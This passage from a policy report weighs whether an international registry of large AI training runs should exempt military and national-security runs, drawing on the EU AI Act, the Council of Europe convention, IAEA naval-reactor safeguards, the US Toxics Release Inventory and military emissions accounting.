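The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, and the duty to report a large training run concerns the model. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool, with one or more models inside it. Read literally, the act would require a contractor to notify the Commission if it sold a defence ministry a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* likewise lists both systems and models under the research exemption but only systems under the military one. A defence ministry would reply that the act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, and that a model inside an exempt system should also be exempt. No court appears to have settled the point.

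The notification rule would suit a registry well. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must give notice within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, according to Recital 112 (Mishcon de Reya's copy). The laboratory with 50,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day of its run, and would have expected this for months beforehand.

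But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A laboratory that kept its model to itself could argue that it never had to notify.

Lawyers can argue either way about whether the EU AI Act covers models that developers use only in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out several grounds for covering them. The most persuasive relies on Recital 97, which counts a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A laboratory that turned its model into an assistant for its own staff might then have to notify. However, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes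 that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

The act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, without defining the term. Pistillo borrows tests from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it is small in scale, done under controlled conditions, and not aimed at developing a product. A sixty-day run on 50,000 chips is not small, but Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider.

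Even the broadest of these readings would probably not cover a model that an army trained for its own use. The argument from Recital 97 works only if the act covers the system around the model, and it would not cover the army's system, which would be exclusively military.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Article 3 applies the convention to the activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf, which would include both the laboratory in Case A and the contractor in Case B.

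Three later paragraphs of the same article, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), remove much of this coverage. A state doesn't have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The convention also doesn't cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It doesn't cover matters of national defence at all.

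Activities covered by the national-security paragraph must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that the convention still covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls the paragraph a "blanket exemption". That description is fair when applied to reporting, because the conditions protect people from abuse but don't require a state to tell anyone about the activity.

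The defence paragraph has no conditions because, according to the Council of Europe, the drafters took its language from the organisation's founding statute, which excludes national defence from all its work. The paragraph is therefore weak evidence that states consider military AI impossible to include in a treaty. A new registry body would have no such exclusion unless its founders wrote one.

Of the convention's exclusions, the one for research would weaken a registry most. Training happens almost entirely before a developer makes a system available, so a registry that copied this wording would exempt nearly every run, including civilian ones. The convention still requires states to exchange useful information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research, but it has no similar provision for defence.

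States that join must also report to one another within two years, and periodically after that, on what they have done to apply the convention. These reports concern laws and policies and wouldn't list training runs.

The Council of Europe's AI convention isn't yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

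### The UN panel, South Korea and US inventories

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and limited it to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on the opportunities and risks of AI in an annual report, but they have no power to collect information about training runs. If member states later built a registry on the panel's mandate, it would exclude military runs unless the Assembly made a new decision to include them.

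South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets safety duties for AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet further criteria. The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry. State bodies can be "AI business operators" under the act, so a public laboratory isn't automatically exempt. However, the act excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree.

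Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, and they reported more than 1,700 uses for 2024. Under White House instructions from April 2025, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, which are roughly those that hold classified information or directly support intelligence work, military command or weapons. The Department of Energy must therefore list an office chatbot but not classified weapons work on its El Capitan supercomputer. Even a complete inventory wouldn't register training runs, because it records how agencies use AI, not how much computation went into training it.

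### What an exemption can remove

Exemptions in a registry treaty could remove an actor, a purpose, a place, or only some of the information about a run.

| What the exemption removes | Example | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | US inventories leave out the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | The rule names the bodies, but the government chooses which body does the work |
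| A purpose | The AI Act, South Korea's act and the Council of Europe convention | The government or contractor at first; EU courts can review the AI Act's exclusion |
| A place | A treaty could exempt data centres on military bases | The state, if it can decide what counts as a base |
| Some information | An EU treaty clause lets member states withhold security secrets | The state, though EU courts can review its decision |

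An exemption is self-judging if the state that benefits from it also decides when it applies, without outside review. The Council of Europe convention's exemption comes closest to this. The convention has no court of its own, and the conference of its member states can only help them settle disputes amicably. A human rights court might examine what a state did with an AI system, but would be unlikely to hear a complaint that the state had failed to disclose one.

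In law, governments can't decide for themselves whether the AI Act's national-security exclusion applies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that the EU's Court of Justice interprets security exceptions narrowly. In a 2020 case on communications data, the court held that the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity, and that EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private companies. The AI Act's exclusion also covers contractors, so it arguably conflicts with that case law, and a future ruling could narrow the exclusion. Until then, the European Commission and national authorities have to enforce its limits, and some governments may stretch it to cover policing or border control.

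The EU clause on secrets seems to let each state decide what to withhold, because it refers to information whose disclosure a state "considers" contrary to its essential security interests. Similar wording in world trade law has limits. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel decided that Russia couldn't justify blocking Ukrainian goods simply by declaring a security emergency. The panel checked for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that it did. A registry treaty could allow the same kind of review, but the reviewers would need some of the information about the run that the state wants to withhold.

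### A model that doesn't have a purpose yet

Suppose a government laboratory trains a general-purpose model on 100,000 H100s for sixty days. At 40 percent of peak performance, the run uses about 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP. When the run starts, nobody has decided what the model is for. On day 75, the science ministry takes a copy to help researchers, and the defence ministry takes another for its intelligence analysts.

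If the exemption applied to actors such as the defence ministry, reporting would depend on who owned the laboratory. A run whose eventual use was half military and half civilian research would be listed if the laboratory belonged to the science ministry, but not if it belonged to the defence ministry. This rule would be easy to apply at first, but a government could avoid reporting a project by moving it to an exempt ministry.

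An exemption for places would depend on where the chips were, so if a run were split between exempt and non-exempt sites, only part of it might count toward the reporting threshold. If 60 percent of the training took place at a military base and 40 percent at a civilian data centre, the civilian part would come to about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below a 10^26 threshold, so the state might report nothing. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count the whole run if any part of it took place outside the base.

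An exemption limited to sensitive information would be the clearest option. The run would appear in the registry from the start, with its site and other sensitive details withheld. The decision on day 75 would change the entry's stated purpose from general use to a mix of science and national security.

An exemption based on purpose can't be applied reliably on the first day of a run, because the model's purpose hasn't been decided yet. If the treaty exempted only runs "exclusively" for national security, as the AI Act does for systems, the laboratory should report this run. But the government could claim that it planned only military uses, leave the run out, and change its mind after training. If the treaty exempted anything "related to" national security, as the Council of Europe convention does, the government could leave out almost any general-purpose model, since an intelligence service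 could find a use for most of them.

Inspectors couldn't tell whether a training run was for national security by looking at the run itself. A model meant for chemists and a model meant for intelligence analysts can be trained on the same chips and data, using the same number of FLOP. The differences often come later, when someone fine-tunes the model, connects it to secret documents or decides which requests it should refuse.

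Export controls have the same difficulty. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined how they apply to AI and found that officials can sometimes infer a model's purpose from its training data. Arms manufacturers often collect and label their own data, and a large set of labelled images of tanks suggests a military use. This doesn't work for general-purpose models. An exemption based on purpose would therefore be easiest to apply to narrow military models, most of which are far below the reporting threshold and so wouldn't need it.

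The treaty could require a state to report an exempt run if the model later went into civilian use. The registry would then record the run, but too late to give any warning of it. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* describes a similar problem in the EU. In it, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checks at the point of civilian use come too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data and trained the model.

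### The case for leaving national security out

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a detailed case for regulating civilian AI first. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries whose regulators met common standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

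Their definition of civilian AI includes more than AI made by companies. It covers everything except AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A civilian-only registry using this definition would cover a public laboratory that trained a model for chemists. It would probably leave out the nationalised project in Case D if the government ran it for security reasons. The contractor in Case B would be borderline, because a defence contract may or may not amount to direct state authority.

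Trager and colleagues give three main reasons for starting with civilian AI. Private companies lead the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, and the US government about $3 billion. International civilian regulation also has working precedents, such as aviation safety, while arms control is slow and often fails. They want states to negotiate rules for military AI in parallel, without delaying the civilian rules. Experience with monitoring civilian AI could later help with monitoring military AI.

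Later events support their point about arms control. Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that states still hadn't agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons after more than ten years of talks. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, 63 countries endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible use. China, India and Israel took part but didn't endorse it, and the organisers hadn't invited Russia. Governments that won't endorse a voluntary text on military AI are unlikely to accept a binding duty to list their military training runs. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* treats the Council of Europe's exclusions as the usual compromise needed to satisfy many nations at once, and a registry might have to make the same one.

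Trade penalties would also work badly against armies. A country that broke civilian rules could lose export markets for its AI products, but a military model used only inside the ministry isn't exported. States would need another way to enforce a duty on defence ministries, and they might not have one.

Disclosure could also harm a country even if it revealed no technical details. A state that declared no military runs for three years would be telling its rivals that it depended on commercial models or had fallen behind. A state that went from declaring one run a year to four might set off the kind of race that a registry is meant to prevent. The burden would also fall more heavily on countries with a free press and an independent parliament. Officials there would find it hard to hide a large project and would probably declare it, while a more closed government could sign the same treaty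 and leave its projects out.

False declarations about military runs could also damage the civilian part of the registry, because people who assume governments lie about those runs might stop believing the other entries. On this view, a registry that openly covers only civilian AI is more useful than one that falsely claims to cover everything.

### The case for including it

Some of the most dangerous training runs may be military. A defence ministry might train a model to break into computer networks, and would have good reason to remove the refusals that a commercial developer builds in. Outside researchers couldn't test the model. Trager and colleagues accept that competition between armies can be fiercer than competition between firms, and that states trailing the leaders may have the strongest incentives to neglect safety.

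Defenders of an exemption can answer that armies already check their own equipment. The Tech Policy Press article includes this view, citing the procurement, certification and operational standards that defence systems must meet. Such checks may well make a model safer, but other countries would learn nothing about the training run from them.

Civilian training runs could also move to exempt sites. A company that wanted to hide a large run from competitors could take on a defence contract and carry out the run in an exempt data centre. Its government might encourage this to protect a national champion. Suppose a country's developers carry out ten runs a year of 2 × 10^26 FLOP each, then move four of those runs to exempt sites. The registry's total for that country would fall from 2 × 10^27 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would look like a 40 percent slowdown even though the developers were doing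 as much training as before.

Rivals would have little reason to trust a registry that left out national-security runs. If it listed ten runs but the country had enough chips for fifteen, the remaining chips might be running existing models for customers or training a secret military one. If states had to report every run, other members could ask about the difference, and a false answer would breach the treaty. An exemption would let the government lawfully decline to answer. Each side might then assume the other was secretly training military models and speed up its own programme.

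Whether an exemption for national-security runs makes sense depends on what the registry is for. If governments want early warning of powerful commercial models, or a way to make sure that companies test them, an exemption would do little harm today. It would do much more harm if governments wanted reassurance about one another's military programmes, or if they took over more AI development.

### Exempting the details but not the run

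A compromise would let states withhold details of a run on security grounds, but not its existence. For the model whose purpose is undecided, the government would declare the run and its size band before training started, but could keep the site, data and test results secret. The duty to register wouldn't depend on the model's purpose, so a government couldn't escape it by changing its plans.

States that found even this too revealing could report an annual total for their national-security runs. If a government declared two runs totalling 5 × 10^26 FLOP, both above the 10^26 threshold, the larger must have used between 2.5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Other states would learn roughly how big the programme was, but not when in the year the runs took place. They would also lose the early warning, because a run could have ended most of a year before they heard of it.

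Sometimes the most important secret about a project is that it exists. A small country with a single military run would reveal its whole programme by declaring that run, while a large country could hide one project among ten. Some governments would refuse to join a registry that required them to declare military runs, and others might join but leave out their most secret ones.

A nearly empty entry could also alarm other states more than it reassured them. "National security" might describe a model that plans deliveries of spare parts or one that finds weaknesses in power grids, and a cautious rival would prepare for the second. A government could also declare a fictitious run to make its programme look stronger, so the registry would need some way to check that declared runs were real.

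Governments might label too many runs as national security, because doing so would protect commercial secrets with no downside. The treaty could discourage this by making each exemption expire after, say, five years unless a minister renewed it in writing. The registry could also publish the share of each country's runs whose details were withheld. If one country withheld details for eight runs in ten and its neighbours for one in ten, the neighbours would know to ask about the difference.

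If a major power rejected even this compromise, negotiators could start with civilian runs and set a date for adding military ones. The registry would start sooner, but that power would have less reason to agree to add military runs once it was already receiving everyone else's civilian data.

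## What happened in other regimes that left the military out?

Negotiators and lawmakers in other fields have started with civilian activity and added the military later, with mixed results. An American register of toxic chemicals covered only private factories in 1987 and added military bases from 1994. For more than fifty years, nuclear safeguards have let the nuclear-armed states decide what to open to inspection. In greenhouse gas accounting, most military fuel probably appears in national totals, but few countries show how much of it their armed forces burn.

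### Uranium for submarine reactors

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to confirm that none has gone into a bomb. The duty covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on a state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. This is state reporting, so the duty applies whether a company or a ministry holds the material.

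The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so a reactor-powered submarine with ordinary torpedoes is legal. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2017) explains that the negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, added paragraph 14 to accommodate such reactors. The paragraph lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards while using it for a permitted military activity.

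The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity. It must confirm that the material isn't subject to an earlier promise of peaceful use, and that none of it will go into weapons while safeguards are off. The two sides then agree on an arrangement stating, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

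The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It can't approve or reject the submarine, or demand classified information about it. A state can therefore keep the reactor's design secret, but it can't lawfully hide that it has withdrawn uranium. This resembles the compromise of exempting a training run's details but not its existence.

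The drafters also meant the exemption to be short. According to Rockwood, they agreed that enriching, transporting, storing and reprocessing uranium aren't inherently military, even when the uranium is for a submarine. Safeguards should therefore continue until late in fuel production and resume soon after the fuel leaves the reactor. But the drafters left this understanding out of the text, and inspectors without access to classified information may struggle to tell where the military stage begins.

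Canada was the first country to explore the paragraph 14 procedure, in the late 1980s. It planned to send uranium to a nuclear-armed state, which would enrich it and build it into reactors for Canadian submarines. One option was to withdraw the uranium from safeguards before it left Canada. The IAEA wanted the withdrawal to come much later, but Canada was also considering a direct transfer between the two militaries, which would avoid paragraph 14. To prevent that, the IAEA decided to offer early withdrawal as a second-best option. Canada then abandoned the submarines, so nobody signed an arrangement. The episode suggests that a state can get easier terms from an international body if it has a plausible way of going around it.

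### How Australia and Brazil have tested the rule

In September 2021, Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with help from the United States and Britain, under a partnership called AUKUS. It plans to buy or build eight. Their reactors will use weapons-grade uranium, which Australia will receive inside complete, welded power units.

Australia has given the IAEA a good deal of information about the project. In March 2023 it submitted preliminary designs for the new facilities, and two months later inspectors visited a naval base and the future construction site, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report on the Australian programme. Inspectors have since taken environmental samples, and the agency studies satellite images. The uranium hasn't arrived. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna told the IAEA's governing board that, under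 the AUKUS agreement, the partners can transfer it only after Australia has an arrangement under Article 14, its version of paragraph 14.

That arrangement was still under negotiation in June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). When it is ready, the IAEA's director general will send it to the board "for appropriate action". It is unclear from this phrase whether the board must approve the arrangement. The phrase dates from 1978, when Australia asked how the IAEA would handle a withdrawal and the then director general replied that the secretariat must report any use of paragraph 14 to the board.

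Brazil, by contrast, is developing its own submarine reactor and plans to make the fuel, low-enriched uranium, in Brazilian plants already under safeguards. Its agreement with the IAEA, which it shares with Argentina, treats submarine propulsion as a peaceful activity. Its Article 13 therefore provides for "special procedures", whereas paragraph 14 provides for the "non-application" of safeguards. The practical effect is similar, but Brazil can't exclude a facility just by calling it military. Rockwood stresses that Brazil must declare the material and facilities before negotiating any limits on access.

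Brazil proposed its procedures in May 2022. In September 2024, inspectors tested a way to check the design of its prototype reactor while protecting sensitive information, according to the IAEA's report on Brazil, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025), from Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna, noted that the talks had sped up, but they weren't finished. The Brazilian navy expects its submarine in 2034 or later, according to Naval News' *Brazil’s nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group*.

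South Korea has now joined them. It formally asked for talks under its own Article 14 in September 2026 and wants to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November the head of the IAEA welcomed South Korea's commitment to non-proliferation, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026).

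Tariq Rauf, a longtime critic of paragraph 14, considers it a serious loophole. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) expects the three programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium beyond the IAEA's accounting. The agency treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so each thousand kilograms of it would be enough for about 40. Rauf also doubts that countries will always keep their promises. Australia has said it won't enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactor cores, but a later government could change its mind. In 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korea had failed to declare nuclear work, including experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

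The AUKUS partners reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and wrote Article 14 for this purpose. They are right, but the arrangement's text doesn't exist yet, so it is still unclear whether the safeguards will be good enough. China keeps raising the matter at the IAEA, and Britain was still answering criticism there in September 2026, according to the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

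A similar rule for AI would let a state withdraw chips from civilian reporting if it declared how many and for how long. If an army withdrew 50,000 H100s for sixty days, other states could estimate that it had performed about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of peak, but they wouldn't know whether it had trained a new model or run an existing one.

The comparison between uranium and chips is weaker when the exemption ends. Uranium comes back from a submarine, and inspectors can compare it with what went in. Chips come back too, but the army keeps the model they trained and can copy it as often as it likes.

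AI also changes much faster. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Australia has been discussing its submarines with the IAEA for about five years, long enough for 30 consecutive sixty-day training runs. A registry couldn't negotiate a separate arrangement for each military run, so states would have to agree on a standard form in advance.

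### What the nuclear-armed states choose to declare

The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT don't need paragraph 14, because the treaty doesn't require them to accept safeguards. Each has instead signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state offers some or all of its civilian facilities and the IAEA selects which to inspect. All five can withdraw material from safeguards at their discretion. Two of the states promise much more than the other three, but the IAEA inspects few sites in any of the five. The table gives the terms as Rockwood described them in 2017 and the sites that Hiroshima for Peace lists from the IAEA's annual report for 2022.

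| State | What it offers | Sites with safeguarded material in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All facilities except those of direct national-security significance | One storage facility |
| Britain | All facilities, with exclusions only for national security | One enrichment plant and two storage facilities |
| France | Material that France designates | A fuel plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
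| Russia | Limited, as in France's case | One storage facility |
| China | Limited, as in France's case | One power reactor and one enrichment plant |

That makes ten sites in five countries with some of the world's largest nuclear industries. In 2024 the IAEA checked more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Some of this imbalance is deliberate. Inspectors look for material that a state might divert to its first bomb, so there is little point in looking for it in a country that already has nuclear weapons.

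Non-nuclear states, by contrast, have to declare nearly everything. The exceptions are minor, such as uranium still at the mine and small quantities of material. According to the IAEA, all but three non-nuclear members of the NPT had, by mid-2025, brought into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which imposes this duty.

The United States went further than its voluntary offer when it adopted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more kinds of site. American law describes this as completely voluntary. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also forbids the government to declare to the IAEA, or let it inspect, any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national-security significance. Under *National security exclusion*, a Pentagon procurement rule, the United States can declare these exclusions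 unilaterally, so it decides for itself what is exempt.

The same procurement rule covers contractors. If a contractor tells the Pentagon that it must report some activity under the protocol, the programme's manager carries out a security assessment before anything goes to the IAEA. The contractor in Case B, which trains a military model on classified data, could expect a similar assessment before reporting to the registry.

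A clause like the American one would remove some of the largest government machines from an AI registry. The Department of Energy could call almost any run on El Capitan, its nuclear weapons supercomputer, significant for national security. It would have a weaker argument for excluding Solstice, which it has planned for civilian science, but nobody outside the government could challenge its decision. By contrast, Switzerland, which has no nuclear weapons, might have to declare a public model like Apertus in full if the model crossed the threshold.

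The United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power, are both nuclear-armed. Together they accounted for about 90 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. If a registry gave both countries the terms they have under the NPT, compulsory declarations would cover at most the other 10 percent of that performance.

An AI treaty wouldn't have to copy this division. The NPT defines a nuclear-armed state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and AI has no equivalent date. Negotiators could impose the same duties on every member, but the leading states might refuse to join on those terms. A registry without them would miss nearly all the runs that other states worry about.

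### The Toxics Release Inventory

The closest precedent for a registry that only companies report to is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the dangerous chemicals that American facilities release into the air, water and ground. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The first reports from factories covered 1987. Each facility reports its own figures every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes them, so people can look up plants near their homes.

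At first, the law covered only manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees. By the early 1990s, they had to report a listed chemical if they made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The limits apply to each chemical separately, so a plant that used 9,000 pounds each of five solvents would have nothing to report, despite using 45,000 pounds in total. A developer could stay below a compute threshold in the same way by splitting its training into several runs.

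The law didn't cover federal agencies because its definition of a "person" lists companies, states, cities and even government-owned corporations, but not the United States itself. An accident at a chemical company had prompted the law, and Congress aimed the reporting duty at industry. Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the reason for leaving federal agencies out. The FRONTIER Act could also leave them out, because it doesn't define "entity".

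Some military production was always covered, because many weapons factories belong to the government but have private operators, and an operator in a manufacturing industry had to file like any other company. A neighbouring base where soldiers or civil servants did similar work was exempt. Air force depots, for example, did not have to report the large amounts of solvent they used to strip paint from aircraft.

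President Clinton largely closed the gap with Executive Order 12856 in August 1993. The order required federal agencies to report under the 1986 law even if their sites weren't manufacturers, and to aim to halve their combined releases by the end of 1999. The first reports covered 1994 and were due in July 1995. Congress didn't have to pass a new law, and the agencies used the forms companies already used.

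A little under 200 federal sites filed for 1994, and the Defense Department was the largest filer. They reported releases of roughly 10 million pounds, compared with about 2.3 billion pounds for the whole inventory. The missing federal share had therefore been less than half of one percent of the national total, but nobody could have been sure of that until the agencies filed. The small national share was also little reassurance to people who lived beside a large depot.

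The order kept a narrow national-security exemption. An agency head could ask the president to exempt a particular site, under a procedure that required the president to notify Congress within 30 days and give reasons. Agencies couldn't exempt themselves, and there was no general exclusion for military work. If the same approach applied to AI, the Department of Energy would have to file for El Capitan unless the president signed an exemption for that site and told Congress.

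The inventory also left out releases from American bases in foreign countries, and its general exemptions, such as the one for maintaining vehicles, applied to the armed forces as well as to companies. The EPA had less power over federal agencies than over companies because it couldn't take another federal department to court.

The comparison with training runs is good on who files but weaker on secrecy, because a foreign government learns very little from how much paint stripper an air base uses. It would learn more from the size of a training run, so defence officials would resist an AI version of the order much more strongly.

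An executive order is also easy to undo. Clinton replaced this one in 2000, and later presidents replaced its successors. The 2024 proposal for AI reporting ended when the order behind it was revoked. A country that used an order to bring its agencies into an AI registry would do well to put the duty into law afterwards.

### Military fuel in greenhouse gas accounts

A greenhouse gas inventory is a country's account of its emissions. Emissions from fuel are in principle simple to calculate, by multiplying the tonnes burned by the carbon dioxide each tonne produces. The government compiles the national figures and sends them to the UN climate secretariat, which makes this a form of state reporting. Since armed forces are part of the state, the inventory should in theory cover their emissions too.

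The exclusions came from the negotiations over the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited developed countries' emissions. The Pentagon feared that the limits would restrict its operations abroad. Stuart Eizenstat, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1998 that his delegation had obtained everything the military asked for. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its accounting rules applied to the countries that did.

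People often say that Kyoto exempted the military. It did so only in part. An air force jet burns the same fuel on every flight, but its emissions can end up in three different places:

| Flight | Where the emissions go | In the national total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training flight at home | The country's own energy emissions | Yes |
| Flight to a base in another country | May go under international transport | No, if reported there |
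| Mission in a multilateral operation under the UN Charter | A separate line for such operations | No |

The UN's reporting rules also let governments combine categories to protect military secrets. A country might report the training flight's emissions under civilian aviation or under a general category for "other" fuel use. The national total would still include them, but readers couldn't tell how much came from the air force.

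The Paris Agreement of 2015 doesn't mention military emissions. Campaigners welcomed the end of Kyoto's special treatment of the military, but the detailed rules that countries adopted in 2018 still let them combine emissions categories to protect military secrets and report multilateral operations on a separate line. In practice, each government can decide whether to publish a separate military figure. Paris did extend regular reporting to developing countries, including China and India, which had reported much less often under the older system.

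Few governments publish useful figures. The Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British charity, works with academic partners to compare what countries report. It has found reasonably clear military fuel data for only a handful of the roughly 40 developed countries that have been required to file detailed inventories the longest. Others leave the military lines blank, merge them with civilian ones or report implausibly low numbers. Outside that group, most countries with large armed forces give little or no separate information on them.

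Researchers have tried to estimate the missing emissions. Parkinson and Cottrell, in *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022), put the total carbon footprint of the world's armed forces at about 5.5 percent of global emissions, with a range of 3.3 to 7.0 percent. They multiplied the number of military personnel in each region by typical emissions per person at military bases, added emissions from fuel for vehicles, ships and aircraft, and scaled the result up to include suppliers. Only a few countries, such as the United States and Britain, publish enough data for this, so the estimate for an army like China's depends heavily on assumptions.

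Most of the 5.5 percent figure comes from supply chains, such as steelworks and weapons factories, and national inventories generally count those emissions under industry. On the same estimate, the armed forces' own energy use accounts for around 1 percent of global emissions, and much of that is also in national totals under other headings. The share missing from official accounts is therefore probably well below 1 percent, but nobody can calculate it without the data that governments withhold.

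The US military's emissions are the best documented of any military's. Neta Crawford, a political scientist, estimated in 2019 that the US Defense Department had emitted about 59 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2017, more than Sweden or Denmark did. Crawford could do this because the US government publishes energy data for its agencies. But the United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026 and no longer has any duty to report under it.

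This precedent shows that a duty on states doesn't by itself make military activity visible. If each government gave an AI registry only one annual total for the whole country, that total could include military runs without other states learning anything about them. If the rules also exempted runs in "multilateral operations", two allies could avoid reporting a joint project by putting it in that category. Listing each run separately would avoid the first problem.

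Outside estimates would also work less well for AI. Armies of similar size and wealth burn broadly similar amounts of fuel, so researchers can estimate an army's fuel use by multiplying the average per soldier by its number of soldiers. Large military training runs are too rare and irregular to estimate this way, since a country might have none one year and a huge one the next. Fuel sales also provide a fairly reliable check on a country's total emissions, whereas chip sales show only how much training it could have done.

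### How the gaps narrowed, and why some didn't

| Regime | What the rules left out | What narrowed the gap | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in non-nuclear states | Uranium in submarine reactors | Advance notice, and an arrangement that goes to the IAEA's board | Checks on the fuel while the military is using it |
| Safeguards in nuclear-armed states | Everything the state doesn't offer | Voluntary offers and, later, Additional Protocols | Military sites, and civilian sites the state doesn't offer or the IAEA doesn't select |
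| Toxics Release Inventory | Federal agencies | A presidential order in 1993 | Exempted sites and foreign bases |
| Greenhouse gas inventories | Multilateral operations, some fuel for foreign travel and separate military figures | Better reporting by a few states, and outside estimates | A clear military figure for most countries |

The American chemical register closed most of its gap because President Clinton had authority over all the agencies that weren't reporting and could order them, including the air force, to file. No international official can order a country's defence ministry to report, but most heads of government can order their own. A state that wanted to show good faith could therefore tell its agencies to follow the same AI reporting rules as companies before any treaty required it. Other states would still have to decide whether to believe the reports.

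*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Non-proliferation checks began with research reactors and expanded to every nuclear facility in a country. After inspectors missed an Iraqi programme that nearly produced a bomb, governments strengthened the system again. This supports starting an AI registry with civilian runs and adding others later.

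But most of the new duties fell on states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states accepted additional checks only where they chose to, and kept the right to exclude what they considered sensitive. If an AI registry began with civilian runs, its members might find it easy to extend the rules to Switzerland's public laboratories but very hard to include the American and Chinese armed forces.

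The climate agreements never left armed forces out entirely. Governments had to count most military fuel, but the rules let them report it in a form from which outsiders could learn almost nothing. Other states lost little by this, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a tank or a lorry. Governments therefore had little reason to press one another for separate figures. With AI they would have a much stronger reason, because a rival's military model could threaten them directly. The same fear would also make each government less willing to publish its own figures first.

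## What happened in other regimes that included military activity?

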